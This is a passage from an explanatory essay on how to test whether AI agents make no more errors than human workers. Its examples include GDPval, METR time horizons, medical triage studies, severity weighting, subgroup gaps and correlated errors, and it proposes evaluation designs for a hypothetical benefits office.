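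| Features of skin lesions | 6 trained workers | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Comparing chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Rating summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

Models passed in 25 of the 56 combinations. Four worked examples helped, and two models then passed on the summaries in small samples. A single verdict could also hide uneven performance. On skin lesions, every model passed on colour questions but struggled with shape and irregular borders, which also matter when doctors look for melanoma.

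Whether a model passes depends largely on the allowance. When the researchers varied it for four of the models, almost all passed on almost every task once it exceeded 0.3. Below 0.05 they all failed, except on the star ratings. The recommended values lie between 0.05 and 0.3, where the result is most sensitive to the choice. In simulations, a model exactly as reliable as the people passed with fewer than 50 items at an allowance of 0.2, but did not pass when the allowance was below 0.1.

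The recommendation to be most generous when replacing experts is hard to defend. Calderon and colleagues reason that experts cost more and label more reliably. But an allowance of 0.2 lets the expert beat the model on up to 20 more items per 100 than the model beats the expert, and people usually hire experts for work in which mistakes are serious. (Whether a saving should widen the margin at all is the question that divided the drug regulators.)

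### What agreement with people cannot show

A model can agree with people without having any skill. In the summary ratings, the experts gave the top score of 5 for consistency with the original text in 89% of cases. One small model, Mistral, also gave mostly 5s and passed the test on consistency while stronger models failed, although its overall ratings barely correlated with the experts' (0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect). A rule that always answered "5" would probably have done well too. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight, and an evaluator could also test the constant answer as a no-skill baseline.

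A model can also pass because the people it is compared with are unreliable. The online workers who labelled relations between words chose from 16 categories and agreed with one another only 33% of the time. Two models passed the test against these workers even though they matched the majority label on fewer than 40% of the items. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately recruit poor annotators to help a model pass. They ask researchers to report how well the people agree, and to use an allowance below 0.1 when agreement is low.

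Even with excellent annotators, the test counts a correct answer as an error when most of them are wrong, as does any standard based on majority agreement. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal model under their test always gives the majority's answer. The test also treats trivial and serious disagreements alike. It suits a research team that wants labels like those its own annotators would produce, but passing it is weak evidence for handing over decisions that have a right answer.

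### Wins or ties against professionals

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* compares models with people on ordinary professional work. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations with at least four years' experience and an average of 14. Candidates had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each professional wrote a task based on real work and supplied a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a legal document. The tasks take a person about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the person's work with a model's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

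In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons on the 220 tasks that OpenAI has released. In updated results, the top model reached roughly 74%.

GDPval has no stated non-inferiority margin, but counting ties as successes creates one. If 10% of comparisons end in ties, a model exactly as good as the professional would win 45% and score 55% on "wins or ties". A model that scores 50%, which OpenAI's presentation treats as parity, would win 40% and lose 50%. A model can therefore reach parity by this measure even if its loss rate exceeds its win rate by the share of ties, which nobody fixes in advance. With the same 10% of ties, the model that scored 47.6% would win about 38% and lose about 52%.

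A model that wins or ties 74% of comparisons wins more often than it loses unless nearly half of all comparisons are ties. This suggests superiority, which can be tested without a non-inferiority margin.

Noisy grading also pulls scores towards 50%. Two professionals who judged the same pair agreed 71% of the time. If each pair has a right answer and graders err independently, each grader is wrong in nearly 18% of cases, and a score's distance from 50% shrinks by about a third. A model whose work was better in 40% of comparisons would win about 43.5% of them, and a strong model's lead would shrink in the same way. The grading was only partly blind, because the models' outputs had recognisable features. Grok, for example, sometimes mentioned its own name.

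The human side of GDPval is one person's product for each task. Reviewers checked each task five times on average and the professionals revised it, so the products may be more polished than a normal day's work. GDPval does not measure how often a second professional's product would beat or tie the first's.

GDPval could become a formal non-inferiority test if a second professional did each task, graders compared both the model's work and the second professional's with the original, and the evaluator set a margin on the difference between their win-or-tie rates. If the model and the second professional got different results on 45% of tasks, a 10-point margin would require about 470 tasks and a 5-point margin about 1,900, more than the 1,320 in GDPval's full set. At seven hours each, 1,900 tasks would take professionals about 13,000 hours before grading starts. Using several graders per task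 would reduce the number of tasks needed. The released set has only five tasks per occupation, so it cannot yet support claims about a single occupation.

Losing products also vary widely in quality. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals rate a sample of GPT-5's losing products. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the person's product. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". Since GPT-5 lost roughly 60% of its comparisons, this suggests that nearly a fifth of all its products were unusable. Nobody rated the professionals' products on the same scale, so we cannot tell from these figures whether people produce unusable work less often.

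The study also estimated how much time is saved if a professional checks the model's work. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as a person. But checking took 109 minutes on average, and the professional had to redo the task whenever the model's work fell short. With checking and redoing included, the work was only 1.12 times as fast as when a person did it alone. Most of the time saving therefore depends on using the agent's work unchecked, which a non-inferiority test has to justify.

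Later users of GDPval have moved further from the human comparison. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, credits a model with a task's value whenever it wins or ties, and uses a language model as the judge. Any two of the three judges it compared agreed on 72–77% of verdicts. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, reports its version of the benchmark in Elo points, a rating system from chess. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 44% of direct comparisons. Such ratings compare agents with one another, and can be used to compare them with people only if human work is included in the same contests.

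### Tasks measured in human time

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures how hard a task is by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes in about half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. According to *WeirdML time horizons*, the people timed were professional contractors with about five years' experience on average, who had the same resources as the agents and could use AI on some tasks.

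In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. They also find that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

A model's time horizon does not show whether the model succeeds as often as people do. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people 27 hours, but the human times come from people who finished the tasks, so they leave out those who failed. If 80% of skilled people complete tasks of that length, the model is 30 percentage points behind them, and if only 40% do, it is 10 points ahead.

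*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that leaving out failed human attempts had made models look worse than they are. Counting those attempts raises time horizons by 28–47%, since a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. The human times are also uncertain, and an error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could become 12 or 62. The rate of progress over time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is much more secure than any comparison with people at a given moment.

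"Usually match or beat" is closer to a non-inferiority claim, but it describes how often the model keeps up with people, not how far it falls behind when it doesn't. An agent that is slightly better than people on seven tasks and disastrous on three still fits that description. It would fail a test with a margin on the average difference, provided the score reflects how bad the failures are.

The number of attempts matters too. In METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both found solutions to one optimisation problem that beat those of all nine human experts. The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. This is a fair advantage in optimisation, because a program can measure every attempt and keep the best. A benefits office gets no such advantage from an agent that produces ten different decisions on a claim, because nobody knows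 which one is right.

This may partly explain why the agents' results depend so much on the kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

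METR's data could support a formal test without much new work. The evaluator would count every human attempt, including failed and unfinished ones, and compare the success rates of people and the agent on the same tasks under the same time limit. Since both the people and the tasks are samples, the analysis would follow the multi-reader design from radiology. It would also have to correct for which people attempted which tasks. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger people may have received the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look easier than they are.

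### Agents that decide real cases

In the comparisons above, nobody's claim, job or account depended on what the agent produced. Work with such consequences differs from the test tasks in ways that probably favour people. GDPval leaves out tasks that need private personal data, an organisation's own software or communication with others, and a claims handler's work involves a good deal of all three. Its tasks also come with full instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut these to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

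Testing an agent in such a role requires a margin and a group of people who decide cases during the same period. Content moderation is among the easier roles to test, because a platform can send the same posts to its moderators and to the agent, and a panel can later review any post, whether it stayed up or came down. The platform needs separate margins for posts wrongly removed and posts wrongly left up.

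Hiring has the same selective-labels problem as bail decisions. An employer learns how well the people it hires perform, but not how rejected applicants would have performed, so it has no outcome data on applicants the agent would have hired but the recruiters rejected. The employer could interview a random sample of the applicants rejected by either the agent or the recruiters. This would show whether the first stage is losing good candidates, but not how they would have performed in the job.

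Arbitration between two parties is even harder to evaluate, because often nothing that happens later shows which award was right. Agreement among arbitrators may be the only standard available, and the alternative annotator test suits that case. Three arbitrators and the agent could each decide the same closed disputes independently. The allowance should then be based on the harm a wrong award does to the losing party, who gains little from a cheaper arbitrator.

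## Can an agent pass and still do more harm?

A sound test with a well-chosen margin limits how many more mistakes the benefits office's agent makes than its caseworkers do. But the total doesn't show how serious the mistakes are, who suffers from them, whether they happen all at once, or how many are later corrected. Similarly, the European Medicines Agency warns in its draft guideline that meeting the margin does not automatically mean that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency treats "non-inferior safety", meaning no unacceptable rise in side effects, as a separate aim.

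### The same number of errors, with different consequences

Suppose that the staff and the agent are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims. The agent's excess error is zero, so it passes, even if its mistakes are more severe. Some mistakes are mild, such as a small overpayment. Others are moderate, such as a refusal that delays a valid claim by a month, and a few are grave, leaving someone without money for food or rent. To account for severity, an evaluator can weight each kind of mistake and compare the totals. The table applies three sets of weights, adapted from recent AI evaluations, to invented counts.

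| | Staff | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mild errors | 50 | 63 |
| Moderate errors | 45 | 22 |
| Grave errors | 5 | 15 |
| All errors | 100 | 100 |
| Total with weights of 1, 8 and 24 | 530 | 599 |
| Total with weights of 1, 5 and 10 | 325 | 323 |
| Total with weights of 1, 3 and 4 | 205 | 189 |

The agent is 13% worse on the first scale, level on the second and 8% better on the third.

The first scale comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they kept the ranking of AI systems stable, which suits a leaderboard but doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of voice agents, weights threats to life at 10, financial loss at 5 and poor service at 1. The third scale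 loosely follows *IatroBench* (2026), which weights medical emergencies at 4, other crises at 3 to 3.5, and cases where caution is the right answer at 1.

Ignoring severity is also a weighting choice, because it counts every mistake equally. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* ranked 32 systems by accuracy and by weighted risk, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.48. Two of the systems handled ordinary calls correctly but followed the caller's words on about 70% of the calls where they should have held back.

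Weights also let an agent make up for one grave error by avoiding 24 mild ones, a trade that many people would reject however many mild errors it avoided. They make the result noisier too, because a few heavily weighted errors dominate the total. With the staff's figures above and weights of 1, 8 and 24, a test with the same relative margin needs more than twice as many claims as one that simply counts errors. *IatroBench* checked that several of its main findings held with and without weights, and an office can do the same with several weighting scales. If the verdict changes with the scale, as it does in the table, the disagreement is about values, and more data will not settle it.

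Setting a separate limit for each kind of error keeps an agent from passing by offsetting too many errors of one kind with fewer of another. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* set three limits in advance for a system that tells people how urgently to seek care. The upper end of each confidence interval had to fall below its limit.

| Error | Cases | Rate | 95% interval | Limit | Result |
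|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case sent to less urgent care | 28 of 406 | 6.9% | 4.6–9.8% | 5% | Failed |
| Non-urgent case told to manage alone | 56 of 305 | 18.4% | 14.2–23.2% | 15% | Failed |
| Case sent to more urgent care than needed | 40 of 364 | 11.0% | 8.0–14.7% | 30% | Passed |

Together these are 124 errors in 770 cases, or 16.1%, with an interval whose upper end is just below 19%. The same system would have passed a test with a single limit of 20% on all errors.

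Setting a separate limit for each type of error still leaves the result dependent on how evaluators define that error. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates of under-triage (advice that is not urgent enough) from 2% to 17%. It suggests that the lowest figure may reflect a narrower definition. Serious errors are also rare, so ruling out an increase takes very large samples.

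Scoring only the final answer can hide serious errors too. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese hospital to seven AI systems, which had to decide at each stage using only the evidence available by then. In 55.2% of the cases where a system reached an acceptable diagnosis, it had made at least one decision along the way with moderate or severe potential for harm. Most of the failures were omitted urgent steps or conclusions drawn too early. On a set of American admissions, the figure was 76.2%. These rates cover only AI systems, so they do not show that physicians would have done better, but a non-inferiority test on final diagnoses would have missed such decisions by either the AI or the physicians.

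### The cost of correct decisions

An agent can also do harm through decisions that no accuracy test counts as mistakes. In a study in the journal *NEJM AI*, Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 outpatient and emergency visits and asked for care plans. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), the AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit at the rates paid by Medicare, the American public insurer, compared with $97 for the treating physicians' plans. The systems built for medicine were no more restrained than general chatbots.

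Extra tests accounted for about half of the gap and extra referrals for most of the rest. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that physicians ordered no tests in 66.5% of visits and the AI systems added tests in 45–79% of those visits. Average costs for individual systems ranged from $209 to $599. Instructions to save money narrowed the gap but did not close it.

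An evaluation of diagnostic accuracy would not detect a needless blood test, because the test does not make the diagnosis wrong. Some safety evaluations would also miss it. Wu and colleagues, for example, told their reviewers to rate only medical harm to the patient, not financial harm. An agent could therefore do well on both kinds of evaluation and still triple the cost of care.

Some of the extra spending may be worthwhile. Nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines in ordering something the physician had left out. The AI systems also had only notes, while the physicians had examined the patients, so the systems may reasonably have ordered more tests. Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Medical Economics* reports that Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator improved accuracy at lower cost on difficult cases. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice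 Recommendations* (2026) cites a primary care study in which physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than a conversational AI's. The *NEJM AI* result is therefore good evidence about routine visits but weaker evidence about hard diagnoses.

The finding matters most when a hospital uses the agent because it is cheap. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of Kenyan clinics, reports that running the model cost half a US cent per patient. The extra care in the American study cost $217 per visit, which would cancel out any smaller saving on physicians' time. A hospital can guard against this by setting a second non-inferiority margin on the cost of the care ordered.

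### Passing overall and failing a minority

The benefits office's original agent made 115 mistakes in 1,000 claims and passed. Suppose that 100 of those claims came from people writing in a second language, and that the staff were wrong on 10% of claims both in this group and among the other 900. The agent could have made 25 of its mistakes on the second-language claims and 90 on the rest. It would then have matched the staff on the 900 claims but made two and a half times as many mistakes as they did on the second-language claims.

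As with hard claims, a gap in a small group has little effect on the average. If the agent matches the staff for everyone else, it can pass even a large study with a margin $M$ while having a true gap of nearly $M/s$ in a group that makes up a share $s$ of claims. With a 5-point margin and a group that makes up a tenth of claims, that gap can be nearly 50 points.

Language is a realistic example. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* gave models the same medical cases in English and Polish and asked how urgent each one was. GPT-5 was right in 93.1% of cases in English and 86.7% in Polish. The gap was 16.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and 17.2 for Llama 3.3. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the percentages imply only about 30 cases in each language, too few to detect even large gaps reliably. Similarly, *ChatGPT Health performance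 in a structured test of triage recommendations* found no significant effect of race or sex in 960 responses, but its confidence intervals did not exclude differences that would matter to patients.

A group can also consist of cases that share a medical feature. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as strokes but under-triaged 52% of all the emergencies in the test. Emergencies are a small share of the questions people ask a chatbot, so a chatbot could easily do well on average despite this failure.

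Testing each group separately takes far more claims. With a 10% error rate and a 5-point margin, the agent and the humans must each decide about 760 claims from the group. If the claims are sampled at random, each side needs about 7,600 in total for a group that makes up 10% of claimants, and 76,000 for one that makes up 1%. If the agent must pass in ten groups and each test has 90% power, a good agent passes all ten only about 35% of the time. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 1,300 claims per group on each side.

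The office can reduce the work by sampling more claims from small groups. It still cannot test every combination, such as older people who write in a second language and have a rare illness. It has to test only a few groups, chosen in advance because it has a specific reason to worry about them, and publish the intervals for the rest.

Comparing the agent with caseworkers within each group can also preserve an existing injustice. If caseworkers are wrong on 20% of second-language claims and 9% of others, an agent that is wrong on 22% and 9%, respectively, may pass in both groups. The office should also compare the agent's error rates across groups and decide whether to accept the gap.

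### One mistake, many times

Some caseworkers will read a new rule correctly, and those who misread it will probably do so in different ways. An agent that misreads the rule can repeat the mistake on every claim the rule covers until somebody notices.

Let $n$ be the number of decisions, $p$ the error rate and $\rho$ the average correlation between the errors on any two decisions. The variance of the number of wrong decisions is

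$$np(1-p)\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

For 1,000 decisions at a 10% error rate, $np(1-p)$ is 90. If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{90} \approx 9.5$ wrong decisions. If $\rho$ is 0.05, the variance is $90 \times 50.95 \approx 4{,}586$ and the standard deviation is about 68.

The average is 100 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims with or without the correlation. If errors are independent, a batch of 1,000 claims will almost always contain between 70 and 130 of them. With the correlation, some batches will contain very few and others several hundred. If the underlying error rate varies between batches according to a beta distribution, a standard model for rates, nearly one batch in ten will contain more than 200. An appeals team that can handle 100 mistakes a month may not cope with 300.

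A test on one batch cannot measure this spread. The usual confidence interval accounts for the random choice of claims from one period, but not for the new rules, forms and software updates that would raise or lower the agent's errors together in the next. With $\rho = 0.05$, 1,000 decisions from one batch provide about as much information on the long-run error rate as 20 independent ones.

Repetition also matters to individuals. If two caseworkers each wrongly refuse 10% of valid claims and their errors are independent, someone with a valid claim who applies once to each has a 1% chance of two wrong refusals. If an agent with the same error rate repeats its first decision, the chance is 10%. Caseworkers also share mistakes, since they follow the same manual. Once the office finds an agent's mistake, it can correct it everywhere with one change, but it would have to retrain caseworkers one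 by one.

The value of 0.05 is only an illustration. The published measurements cover a related issue, whether different models get the same questions wrong, which determines how well a second model can check the first.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

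People are a better check on a model than another model is, though an imperfect one. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the correlation between the errors of two models was 0.60, and between those of people and models it was 0.41. If the same correlations held and each decision maker were wrong on 10% of claims, a second model would also be wrong on 64% of the first model's mistakes, and a person would be wrong on 47% of them. If the errors were independent, either would be wrong on 10% of them.

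Models do not always agree, however. Researchers writing for Penn LDI, a health policy institute, asked six models four difficult questions about hospital care and found significant disagreement, possibly because the questions had no single right answer.

Offices that use the same agent can make the same errors. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that society can be worse off when many organisations adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each used before. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the exclusion is error. *Algorithmic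 Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical assessment, doubts that a single algorithm raises the risk of excluding people everywhere. It gives more support to the objection that using one algorithm is informationally worse than using several.

### Appeals, explanations and colleagues

Many wrong decisions are later corrected because a colleague notices the mistake, the claimant phones, or a tribunal overturns the refusal. Suppose the staff and the agent each make 100 mistakes, and others correct 50 of the staff's but only 20 of the agent's, because nobody works alongside it. A test that scores only first decisions would record a tie, even though the staff leave 50 lasting errors and the agent leaves 80. The office should also score both sides several months later, after any corrections and appeals.

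Having a person check the agent's decisions is only a partial remedy. Chen and colleagues cite a real-world deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final clinical records. In their own study, AI systems fixed 24.8% of errors when a reviewer only rejected the decision and told them to reconsider, and 73.6% when the reviewer explained the problem and the right action. But 30.2% of the cases corrected after an explanation then contained a new, potentially unsafe decision within the next two stages, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. An appeal that only sends the claim back to the agent is therefore a weak safeguard, and the office should also check what the agent does after a correction.

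Claimants also need a reason for the decision before they can challenge it. A language model can write a plausible letter justifying a wrong refusal, which might discourage a valid appeal. The office can test this by giving welfare advisers wrong decisions made by caseworkers and by the agent, each with its letter, and comparing how many of each they spot.

Someone also has to be accountable for the outcome. According to epocrates's summary of the JAMA essay on autonomous medical AI, American regulation and liability rules still assume a supervising human, and payment systems have no category for care without a clinician. An office that used an agent without a supervising human could likewise pass its accuracy test and still have nobody with the authority to reverse a decision or the duty to compensate the claimant.

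### Requiring the agent to be better

One response is to accept an agent only if it makes significantly fewer errors than the staff. The European Medicines Agency says that this may be the only feasible design when a trial's ability to detect differences is doubtful and a placebo group is impossible. Requiring superiority also removes the need to agree on a margin, and fewer errors could offset some of the harms that the test does not measure. But a superiority test on average errors can miss the same harms as a non-inferiority test. An agent that makes half as many mistakes could still make more serious ones or serve a minority group badly.

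Requiring an agent to prove superiority can also keep a human service in place that is worse or reaches fewer people. An agent exactly as accurate as the staff would fail a superiority test 97.5% of the time, no matter how many claims the office tested it on. Suppose the office has enough caseworkers for 30,000 of its 40,000 yearly claims, and the rest wait. An agent that is wrong on 11.5% of claims would decide 8,850 of the 10,000 waiting claims correctly.

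Wu and colleagues illustrate why an AI system's potential for harm should be compared with that of the alternative. The systems they tested made recommendations with potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly by leaving out something important, while doing nothing had that potential in 37%. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* found that every model tested scored significantly higher than local doctors and nurses. One model scored an average of 0.83 points out of 5 higher than the doctors. The graders seemed to prefer the models' longer answers, so some of the lead may be due to style.

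The reply is strong when claimants would otherwise get no service. It justifies giving the agent the 10,000 waiting claims, but not the 30,000 that people already decide. It is also less persuasive if the office created the shortage by cutting staff because it expected to use the agent.

### A fixed standard

An office could instead require the agent to stay below a set error rate, regardless of how often people make errors. The study of symptom guidance did this with its limits of 5%, 15% and 30%. A fixed standard needs no human baseline, so it does not become outdated when staff lose skill or loosen as one agent replaces another.

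A fixed standard may have no connection to how well people do the same job. The symptom system failed the 5% limit on urgent cases, but if nurses on a telephone line missed 10%, rejecting the system would harm patients. A system that met the limit could still be much worse than nurses who missed 1%. A fixed standard works best alongside a human comparison, as a limit on grave errors for people and agents alike.

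### Trials that measure outcomes

A randomised trial can measure what happens to people after a decision, including costs, delays and corrected mistakes. Sumant Ranji criticises medical AI research because better scores often fail to make patients healthier, which is an argument for such trials.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at clinics in Nigeria drafted care plans and could revise them after advice from a language model. Academic physicians who later reviewed the notes rated the assisted plans more highly, but physicians who examined the same patients on the spot saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The model only advised the health workers, but an evaluation that relied on notes could mislead in the same way about an agent that replaces them.

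Trials are slow, and the supplier may replace the model before the results arrive. A trial that randomly assigns individual claims can also miss effects on the whole office, such as a surge in appeals or a loss of skill among staff, so researchers may need to randomly assign whole offices instead. If every office uses the same agent, though, this does not average out the errors they share. A trial meant to show that outcomes are no worse also still needs a non-inferiority margin.

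### Partial replacement and staged release

The office could give the agent only part of the work. The urgent-care system from the JAMA dispute, built by the Israeli company K Health, already has a limited role, advising physicians only when its confidence is high. According to Medical Economics (2025), experienced physicians rated 77% of its recommendations "optimal". Aran and colleagues also favour a limited role because they found that a clinician who has seen the patient must still decide which tests to order.

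Suppose the agent decides the 80% of claims on which it is most confident and gets 4% of them wrong, while caseworkers decide the harder 20% and get 20% of those wrong. The overall error rate is 7.2%. If caseworkers would have gotten 7.5% of the easier claims wrong, their error rate on all claims would have been 10%. This arrangement depends on the agent being less accurate when it is less confident, and the office has to compare the agent with staff on the same claims the agent would decide. The arrangement also leaves caseworkers with only hard cases, which may tire them or erode their skill.

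Giving a person the final decision does not necessarily improve the result. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote better plans with AI than without it. They still scored lower than many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good advice. Combining the physicians' plans with all of the AI's suggestions would have scored higher than either. This supports dividing the work according to measured strengths rather than always requiring a person to approve the result.

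Releasing the agent in stages limits how many people an unexpected failure can affect. The office might first run the agent without acting on its decisions, then let it decide 1% of claims, then 10%. It could set in advance the error rates that would stop the expansion. Wu and colleagues call for this kind of continuous safety monitoring in medicine. If the agent decides 100 claims in a batch instead of 1,000, the standard deviation of the number of wrong decisions falls from 68 to about 7, at the same correlation of 0.05. If people keep deciding a random share of claims, the office can compare the agent with current human decisions at each stage.

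Early stages are poor at finding rare harm. If the office decides 40,000 claims a year, a 1% stage covers 400. An agent that makes a grave error on 0.3% of claims, three times the staff's rate of 0.1%, has about a 30% chance of making none in that year. Monitoring also misses errors such as a wrong refusal that nobody appeals, unless reviewers reopen a sample of decisions. The office should therefore base each expansion on the number of decisions reviewed, because months without a complaint may mean only that nobody has noticed the errors.
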